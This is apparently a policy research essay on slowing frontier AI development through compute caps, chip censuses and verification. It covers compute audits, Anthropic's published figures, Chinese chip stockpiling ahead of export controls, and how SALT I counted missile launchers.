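Some work would be hard to classify under any definition. Making a model cheaper to run lowers the price for customers, but it also lets the company run more practice tasks in reinforcement learning. A tool for finding out why a model behaves badly may also help researchers find out why it fails at mathematics. A company can use a test for dangerous abilities to decide whether to release a model, and may also use it to compare training methods. Coding products are especially difficult, since a model that writes better software for customers also writes better software for AI research.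 Larsen and Dean's rule would put most of these cases inside the cap, because it counts work with any positive effect on capabilities.

Counting mixed research as capabilities research settles many arguments, but it can discourage safety work. Suppose a company at its 15% limit wants to spend 2% of its compute on a safety project that would also make its models somewhat more useful. The company would have to cut its other capabilities research by the same amount, and some companies would drop the project instead. Drafters could reduce this problem by adding to the cap the exemption that Lifland and colleagues proposed for mixed research whose code and results a company publishes.

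Disregarding small jobs is sensible while experiments need a lot of compute. It becomes riskier if AI can find important methods using very little. A few thousand GPU-hours would be too few to affect whether a company complied with the cap, but they might produce the most valuable idea of the year. The cap can slow such work only by limiting how many ideas a company can test at scale.

### How wrong the audit could be

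Larsen and Dean think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. In the earlier calculation, this would set the company's research compute back by a little under 10 months instead of nearly 13. An error of this size would weaken the policy but not defeat it. But a small difference between two companies' reports would mean very little, and a company that suspected its rivals of using 21% would want to do the same.

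Larsen and Dean worry most about research on computers outside the reported set and about capabilities work that a company files under another label. Either can happen without an outright lie, because managers under pressure to meet a target may interpret doubtful cases in the company's favor. Larsen and Dean therefore want the reports to state that the company is not doing these things, so that staff cannot leave the matter vague. Undeclared chips are a separate problem, because classifying logged jobs will not reveal them.

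In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht says that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they seem fairly easy to game. He would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He also notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference. A company that already wants to do this loses little by accepting a cap, so its support is little evidence of whether the cap would bind its rivals.

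Leicht's criticism is strongest if the cap has to work alone for years. For one year, an error of a few percentage points seems tolerable, especially since stopping capabilities research entirely would require much of the same auditing. Safety standards and speed limits also depend on measuring capability, and companies can manipulate those measurements in other ways. Leicht also expects that, if nobody has prepared a better option, alarmed politicians will do something blunt, such as shutting down a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

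Blocking internal deployment, which Evan Hubinger prefers, avoids the classification problem because an auditor would check which model a job used without having to judge the purpose of the research. If Lifland is right that such a rule also needs audited records of compute use, a government could start requiring those records now and choose between the two limits later.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would make any reallocation conditional. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would face incentives to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be safe, but companies near a threshold would have reason to stay just below it, or to appear to. Lifland calls a constant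 cap, such as 10%, unconditional pacing. It leaves companies with no threshold to argue about, but it restricts research equally whether or not the danger is real.

A different doubt is whether safety work should get its compute from capabilities research at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. The regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but it can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by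 at most one more percentage point.

Larsen and Dean's cap would move compute the other way, from research to customers, mainly to gain a year of delay. Gan's model limits delay by assumption, so its results are weak evidence against a long slowdown. They are better evidence that a company unwilling to slow down could still do much more for safety.

### Anthropic's figures and the cost of going first

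On 17 September 2026, five days after Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify metrics like these. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company described its methods in detail so that other labs could use them. Wheatley also quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

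Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. Anthropic cautioned that safety's share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

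Neither figure shows how close Anthropic is to a 15% cap, because both are shares of research compute and the cap applies to all compute. If all of Anthropic's research apart from safety counted as capabilities work, that work would take 94% of its research compute, and the company could stay under the cap only if research took no more than about 16% of its total compute. Research takes 68% of total compute in Larsen and Dean's example company, where safety and other non-capabilities work makes up about 6% of research compute (4 parts in 68), the same proportion as at Anthropic.

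One week is also a short sample, and the figures could look quite different a month later if a large training run started or ended that week. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing, which is the effect a working agreement should have. An outsider could not easily distinguish that shift from one a company made to improve its negotiating position.

Whether publishing first would hurt Anthropic depends on how drafters use the numbers. Suppose a rule required every lab to double the share of its research compute devoted to safety, starting from its latest published figure. Anthropic would have to go from 6% to 12%. A rival that waited, defined safety work narrowly and reported 3% would have to reach only 6%. Anthropic's required increase would be twice as large because it had been open and had devoted more compute to safety to begin with.

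A rule that cut every lab's capabilities research by the same proportion would give labs a reason to report that they used a high share of compute for it. If one lab reported 50% and another waited until it could report 70%, a 70% cut would leave them with 15% and 21%. The second lab would gain by expanding its capabilities research before reporting, or by classifying doubtful jobs as capabilities work. Under a common 15% ceiling, labs would instead want to classify those jobs as safety work. Early disclosure would not reduce a lab's allowance under that ceiling, though it would show everyone how far the lab had to cut.

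A regulator could also promise that voluntary figures will never set anyone's allowance. Companies might not believe it, since a later government with no other figures could break the promise. Asking every lab about the same past week would be fairer. The week Anthropic measured ended eight days before lab staff published their open letter on pacing, so companies had less reason then to arrange their compute with a cap in mind. But the other labs would have to reconstruct that week from whatever job records they kept, and by then they would know which answer would benefit them.

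## Counting AI chips, and buying them before the count

A cap on capabilities research limits the share of a company's compute that can go to that research, so somebody has to know how many chips the company has. If an agreement froze chip stocks instead, that number would be the baseline. Limits on models and training runs also need a count because, as Lifland argues, companies could evade nearly any such limit by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

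### Taking the census

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would first require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to report them to their own government. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, but only in monitored facilities. Small clusters would have to move, while large data centres would stay where they are. Governments could encourage owners to report their chips by offering cheap electricity or buying them.

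Governments would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. This is manageable because few companies control the supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips.

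Sales records don't show later transfers of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed giving every advanced chip a unique number in a registry, tracking each transfer, and auditing at random. If a company had secretly sold 1% of its 10,000 registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 300 of the 10,000, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that was missing. Sampling from the registry can't find chips that were never registered.

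Electricity use can help reveal unregistered chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI. Ten thousand H100s therefore need about 14 megawatts, and a substation and cooling equipment sized for that load. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. MIRI's researchers would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power use could hide a data centre's.

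Data centre power capacity can also show that chips are not where their buyer claims. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Intelligence agencies and outside researchers can add other evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and other buyers using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. In permit documents, operators of planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai named the restricted chips they wanted, according to *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* (Tom's Hardware). Trade statistics offer another check because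 two countries record the same shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

MIRI's census would start with the largest clusters. It compares the deadline for each size with the time a cluster needs to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a training run:

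| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registering | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days or less |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

The smallest clusters in each group could not quite finish a prohibited run before their registration deadline, but larger ones could. A cluster of 9,000 chips has until day 10 to register and needs only 1.3 days to finish one. The schedule therefore depends on governments finding most clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement starts, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

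Nobody has come close to completing such a census. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. The search targeted large sites, so a government with legal powers would do better. If governments tracked new production after the census, they would have to search for hidden chips only once. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before any other part of the regime, because violations will require fewer chips as methods improve.

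The search matters more because other forms of verification are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), the LessWrong user David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in late 2025, carried out at the US government's request, shows how a physical count can go wrong. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese firms, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving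 a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Although the audit involved one seller, one customer and complete shipping records, the parties still dispute the result a year later.

### American and Chinese stocks

Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total, which would be about 14 million. These figures are uncertain too, because they come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, but the companies are public and report what they spend.

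China's stock is harder to estimate because many of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the number of chips that weren't smuggled stays the same, the low and high estimates give totals of about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

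Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage at about 9 to 1. If that ratio assumes a Chinese stock of 2 million, uncertainty about smuggling alone means it could be anywhere between 6 to 1 and 11 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a sevenfold gap in 2027 if Washington bargains with Beijing over access, and a twelvefold gap if Washington enforces its controls strictly.

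ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's stock of AI chips from the computing its AI services require, assuming that about 20% of the chips are operating at a given moment. Each percentage point change in that assumption shifts the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the total is simply demand divided by utilisation, the central estimate must be a little under 4 million, about twice the figure that Epoch AI's estimates imply. At 30% utilisation it would be about 2.5 million, and at 10%, about 7.5 million.

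Even an exact count would go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is about 10% a month. At that rate, if inspectors finished counting one country's chips a month after another's, the country counted later would gain about 10% from the delay.

### What a 10% error could hide

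An undercount's share of the stock is a misleading measure of its seriousness, because MIRI's draft limits the number of operations in a training run, and how many operations hidden chips can perform depends on how many chips there are. The table assumes that hidden chips run at half speed and work together.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of a stock of 2 million | Share of a stock of 20 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
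|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 1 year | 100 years |
| 6,300 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 4 days | 1 year |
| 50,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 200,000 | 10% | 1% | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 2,000,000 | 100% | 10% | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

If inspectors missed 10% of a Chinese stock of 2 million chips, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. That run would use five times the training compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to find all but 63 chips.

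This overstates the danger in one respect, because a 10% error would include broken chips, double counting and thousands of small owners, so nobody would have 200,000 chips in one building with fast connections between them. Separate sites could work together on a single run, though less efficiently, and developers are getting better at it. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

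How much a hidden project matters also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) describes a US–China deal in 2029 under which companies publish their AI research and keep scaling up their models slowly. The plan would track 98.5% of chips, at audited locations called whitesites (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). If the stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about eight days, and the stock in 2029 will presumably be far larger. But a secret project would be competing with open ones that had most of the world's compute. Under MIRI's draft, a secret project of the same size would face no competition, because nobody else could train anything above 10^24 FLOP.

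In a freeze on chip stocks, the count determines what each side may keep, so each side's share of the total also matters. A 10% error in the count for the five American companies would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of China's estimated stock. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to demand a more accurate count of American chips than of their own.

### Which chips count

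About 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, assuming a chip starts work about three months after its sale. A company waiting for electricity would want the count to include chips in warehouses, while a rival with no backlog would want to count only chips in use. Counting deliveries is the easiest rule to check against sales records, but it would let a company raise its count by buying chips it has nowhere to install.

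If an entitlement baseline counted every chip on Chinese territory, perhaps a third of China's allowance would come from smuggled chips. If it excluded smuggled chips, their owners would have no reason to declare them, and inspectors would miss the chips they most need to find. An amnesty could solve this, but American officials would have to accept that the chips they had failed to keep out of China now increased its allowance.

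Rented chips could be counted in any of several countries' totals. Megaspeed, which has its headquarters in Singapore, put American-designed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A count by location would assign these chips to the host country, a count by owner to Singapore, and a count by user to China. According to South China Morning Post figures reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Chinese firms have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and could have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Suppose the American stock is 18 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese stock 2 million. If inspectors moved 1 million rented H100-equivalents from the American total to the Chinese one, the ratio would fall from 9 to 1 to less than 6 to 1.

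The question of whom to credit for a chip also arises between companies. Roughly 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were available to rent commercially, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. As with a percentage cap, crediting owners would give most of the allowance to cloud companies and little to developers that rent. OpenAI or Anthropic could then expand only by outbidding other tenants. Counting by location is the simplest rule for inspectors, but owners could change a country's total by shipping chips across a border before the count, much as armies have moved equipment out of treaty zones.

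An allowance could make old chips worth keeping. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and an owner might otherwise scrap it because it uses too much electricity. Under an entitlement baseline, three unused A100s would earn the right to roughly one H100, if the agreement allowed replacements. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a broken chip counts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility.

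Then inspectors must convert different chips into one unit. Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, which makes Google's TPUv7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. This simple method ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under American limits on processing speed, and gave it faster memory than the H100. According to Tom's Hardware, the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 for AI calculations. The table applies that range to 1.3 million H20s, the number that three Chinese firms ordered in early 2025.

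| Measure | One H20 in H100-equivalents | 1.3 million H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed, least favourable to the H20 | 0.15 | 194,000 |
| Processing speed, most favourable to the H20 | 0.30 | 394,000 |
| Speed of reading memory | 1.2 | 1.55 million |

A Chinese negotiator would argue for counting chips by memory speed if the count set an allowance, and by processing speed if it tested compliance with a ceiling. Both measures are defensible. An agreement could avoid the argument by setting separate limits for different kinds of chip, but companies would then buy more of whichever kind had the looser limit.

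### Chinese purchases before each control

Nobody has yet bought chips to raise a baseline in an AI agreement. The closest case is Chinese firms buying chips ahead of American export controls. They began after the US government told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. General rules followed on 7 October. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, which it could sell without a licence.

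Buyers expected that gap to close. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year and another $4 billion worth for 2024. On 17 October the US government announced that it would restrict exports of the A800 and H800 in 30 days. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia had filled its 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, but on 23 October the government told it that the restriction applied immediately. The 2024 orders were of no use to the buyers, which is a reason to treat an order as weak evidence of what a company will have.

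The timing of these purchases is better evidence of stockpiling in 2023 than their size, since Nvidia was trying to move deliveries ahead of a known deadline. The size does not show that the firms were stockpiling, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere after the release of ChatGPT. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to 17% and then 13% in the next two. A firm can also end up with a valuable stock by accident. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek bought about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted them.

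The largest reported purchase by Chinese firms ahead of a rule was of Nvidia's H20 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, The Information reported. IFP's *The H20 Problem* put this at over 1.3 million chips, which would more than double China's existing stock of H20s. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell them to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. At about $12,300 a chip, it had delivered roughly 370,000, so a baseline set from orders would have been more than three times as high as one set from that quarter's deliveries.

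Precaution may explain less than half of the $16 billion. Nvidia's sales to China had been $17.1 billion in the previous year, or about $4.3 billion a quarter, and its worldwide data centre revenue grew 73% over the year to April 2025. If Chinese demand had grown as fast, the firms would have bought about $7.4 billion worth in a quarter, $8.6 billion less than they ordered. Precaution may not explain all of that difference. Some of the orders were probably for delivery over several quarters, and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January had set off a rush in China to run reasoning models, which the H20 handles well because of its fast memory.

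The evidence of stockpiling is clearer for components. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung since early that year. Chinese buyers accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. On 2 December the United States announced export controls on the memory and required compliance from the end of the month, which gave buyers four more weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Chinese firms had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

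Huawei had also collected the processors to go with them. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but TSMC made Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for another customer that passed them on to Huawei. TSMC halted those shipments in October 2024 after a laboratory found one of its dies in a Huawei product. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies, and SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. Since a 910C contains two dies, the higher figure is enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei was evading an existing rule, not buying ahead of a deadline. But a count of China's finished AI chips at the end of 2024 would have missed most of this stock, and a freeze that ignored components would let their owner assemble them into chips afterwards.

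Purchases of chipmaking tools rose too, and ordinary demand explains more of that rise. China's share of lithography machine sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The Netherlands began requiring licences for some of these machines in September, but shipments under existing licences could continue until the end of the year. In December, China imported $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, nearly eleven times as much as a year earlier.

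ASML said it had filled less than half of its Chinese orders in previous years and could catch up because other customers were postponing deliveries. Its figures partly support this, since China's share was still 49% in the first half of 2024, after the deadline. China was also subsidising factories for older kinds of chip. But according to the industry association SEMI, China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose 29% in 2023 while worldwide spending fell by about 1%, and Chinese buyers had good reason to expect more controls. They probably bought the equipment both to fill factories and to prepare for a cut-off.

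### Renting and smuggling in 2025 and 2026

Chinese firms did not rush to stock up again after the H20 restriction. In July 2025 the US government said it would allow H20 sales again, but Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying them and Nvidia sold very few. In December it allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, even though Washington could withdraw its permission at any time. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance, so the Chinese government seems to have restrained buyers who would otherwise have stocked up.

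Chinese firms kept getting restricted chips in other ways. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Renting chips abroad was generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that closed this loophole and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. On 23 November it also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted firms.

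A firm that rents chips cannot stockpile them, because it has none left when its access ends. If rental had been the only way to get advanced chips since 2022, Chinese companies would have entered a freeze with almost no chips of their own. Companies that bought early would have a strong claim under an entitlement baseline that credits owners, so Chinese negotiators would prefer a baseline that credits users, with a reference date before the new rule.

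### A cut-off in supply and a quota

Chinese buyers wanted chips they could keep using when they could no longer buy more. Companies would have the same motive before a freeze, like the lab in the example that builds an extra rack. The export controls are good evidence that large companies will spend billions of dollars because they expect a rule that no government has announced.

The H20 orders are much weaker evidence about quotas. No Chinese firm gained a right to future chips by holding more of them, so none had a reason to buy chips it could not use. If a baseline set future entitlements according to current holdings, firms would have that reason. They would look for the cheapest way to add H100-equivalents to the record, including used A100s that no lab would otherwise want. The H20 orders don't show how far companies would go to do this.

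Chip supply would also be tighter. Chinese firms accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, so they could buy more by outbidding other customers for a modest part of its output. Before a worldwide freeze, every large company would want more chips at once, and TSMC could not expand its factories in a few months. The rush would mostly raise prices and affect which companies got the chips, with a smaller effect on the total number. That number could grow more if talks lasted long enough for factories to expand.

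Talks on a freeze would probably last long enough for companies to buy more chips before the count. The United States could shorten its 30-day notice of chip export controls to six days in 2023, and give none for Nvidia's H20 in 2025, because it did not need the buyers' consent. Governments negotiating a freeze would have to agree on what to count and when, and their companies could follow the talks and keep buying until the date was fixed.

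## What SALT counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, are the best-documented case of two rival governments negotiating a freeze while both kept building weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the talks in November 1969 and signed a pair of agreements, SALT I, in May 1972 and a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. The US government has declassified many of its internal messages, but Soviet files are much less open, so the evidence on how the two sides arrived at their numbers comes mostly from American sources.

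### Launchers and warheads

SALT I counted the launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A launcher is the equipment that fires a missile, usually a concrete shaft in the ground called a silo for an ICBM and a tube in the submarine's hull for an SLBM. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads, the bombs it carries, to separate targets. Replacing a single-warhead missile with a ten-warhead one adds nine warheads but no launchers.

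Satellites could photograph a silo during the many months it took to build, and a submarine once it left the construction hall. They could not show how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors to check.

The two sides did discuss limiting MIRVs. According to the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a secret guide for American officials defending SALT I, the United States wanted to limit testing and deployment. The Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment, but refused the on-site inspection that a limit on production would need. The United States had already tested its MIRVs, so a ban on tests would have kept only the Soviet Union from acquiring them. A ban on production alone would have halted the American programme while Soviet engineers went on testing.

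### The Interim Agreement, clause by clause

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of its two agreements limited missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile launchers for five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I* reproduces the Interim Agreement with the statements the delegations attached.

Article I barred both sides from starting additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but gave no figure for silos. Each side kept what it had, which makes this an entitlement baseline, and an attached statement let each finish any silo under active construction on the day of signature. The American delegation had instructions from July 1971, published as CIA's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), to seek declared totals from each side, but the Soviet Union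 never supplied its own. The OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's in-house historians, counts 1,054 American ICBM launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones. About 90 of the Soviet silos were still under construction and the United States was building none, so only the Soviet Union benefited from the rule on unfinished silos.

The two dates left a small gap. Article I did not forbid starting a silo in June 1972, but the attached statement promised completion only for silos under way by 26 May. The delegations agreed to observe the agreement from signature, but this hardly helped, because the agreement did not prohibit starting a silo in June. The gap lasted five weeks, which was probably too short to matter.

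The Americans had originally wanted earlier dates. For the largest missiles, the July 1971 instructions proposed counting only silos "externally completed" by 31 December 1971. This was meant to let the Soviet Union finish 12 launchers for the SS-9, its heaviest missile, but not a new type of silo in the same fields. Nixon's instructions of March 1972, in CIA's *Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks at Helsinki (SALT VII)* (1972), withdrew that proposal and moved the proposed freeze date for submarine launchers from 31 July 1971 to the day of signature, which turned out to be ten months later. The briefing notes estimated that the Soviet Union built eight or nine submarines a year. At that rate, the later date allowed about seven more submarines, or some 110 launchers.

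Article II forbade converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation declared unilaterally that any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one would count as heavy. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition, and later put the SS-19, a much larger missile, into silos that had held light SS-11s.

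The delegations also agreed that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of silos, meaning by no more than 10–15%. This left the permitted increase in volume unclear, because widening a cylindrical silo by 15% adds 32% to its volume, and deepening it by 15% as well brings the increase to 52%. SALT II replaced the rule with a limit of 32% on volume.

Article III covered submarines. It limited each side to the launchers "operational and under construction" on the day of signature, plus any built as replacements for older ones. A protocol supplied the numbers:

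| | Launchers before replacement was required | Ceiling on launchers | Ceiling on modern submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 62 |

Each new launcher between the first figure and the second had to replace either a launcher on an older submarine or an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by giving up its 54 Titan missiles. A side had to begin dismantling the old launcher when the replacement submarine started sea trials, so it could nearly finish the new submarine before giving anything up. Enforcement was loose, and in 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old ICBM launchers. It finished some months late.

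Article IV let both sides modernise and replace the missiles themselves, so they were free to install MIRVs. Under Article V, each side would check the other with its own satellites and similar means, and neither would interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so Soviet shipyards could go on assembling submarines indoors. The remaining articles gave questions of implementation to a commission set up under the missile-defence treaty, committed the two sides to further talks, and allowed either to withdraw on six months' notice.

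### How the Soviet figure became 740

American analysts could count silos much more reliably than submarines being built in covered halls. Early in 1972, *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt*, sent by two White House staff members to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, reported that recent estimates of the Soviet submarine fleet had been badly inflated. Analysts had noticed submarines leaving the yards in an odd order and concluded that production was speeding up. New photographs showed that production had slowed while the yards built a new version 25 feet longer.

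The earlier estimates implied that the Soviet Union would have 690 to 720 modern submarine launchers, finished or under construction, by the end of May. The corrected figure was about 604, so the earlier estimates were 14% to 19% too high. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from 12 submarines still in the construction halls, which might have 12 or 16 launch tubes each. American officials had already passed the inflated estimates to Moscow through press leaks and remarks by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, to his Soviet counterpart.

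According to a message from Kissinger (1972), the Soviet delegation received instructions on 17 May that set the starting point at 48 modern submarines "operational and under construction". Only boats beyond the 48th would have to replace old launchers. Four days later, Kissinger told Smith to refuse (*Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1972). He wrote that the right number was 41 to 43, which "corresponds to real situation".

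Kissinger gave Soviet officials his account of the number 48 in the Kremlin on 25 May. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, he started from the 41 to 43 boats that the Americans believed existed, then added the new boats that the Soviet Union could build by retiring the missiles on its old G-class and H-class submarines, for a total of 48. Retiring old ICBMs as well would bring it to 62. If he was right, the Soviet side had presented a figure for a future fleet as the current one. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet government, replied that Moscow had learned in March that Nixon accepted 48 modern submarines without counting the old ones. The record does not show which side had misunderstood the other.

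The Americans had proposed 740 launchers on 19 May. On the day of the Kremlin meeting, Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, explained the number to Washington. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 608 to 652 launchers on modern Y-class submarines, finished or under construction. Another 100 on the old G and H classes gave a range of 708 to 752. Smith called 740 a "relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the high end. The baseline also came partly from working backwards from the ceiling of 950, which the two sides had already more or less settled on. The Soviet Union had 209 old ICBM launchers to trade in, and subtracting these from 950 gives 741, which the Americans rounded to 740.

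In the Kremlin, Smirnov multiplied 48 boats by 16 tubes and offered 768. Kissinger suggested three solutions. The sides could include the old submarines' launchers in the total of 740 or 768, or include old nuclear-powered boats in the 48. Or they could state no baseline and require that the next submarine the Soviet Union began after signature replace old launchers. Smith considered the last clearly the best, since it would work whatever the true number was.

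They settled on 740. Smirnov agreed that this figure covered all nuclear-powered submarines, including the H class, which carried about 30 missiles. The Soviet side would not count the roughly 70 missiles on the G class, which ran on diesel engines. Kissinger accepted this on condition that any *modern* missile on any submarine would count towards the 950.

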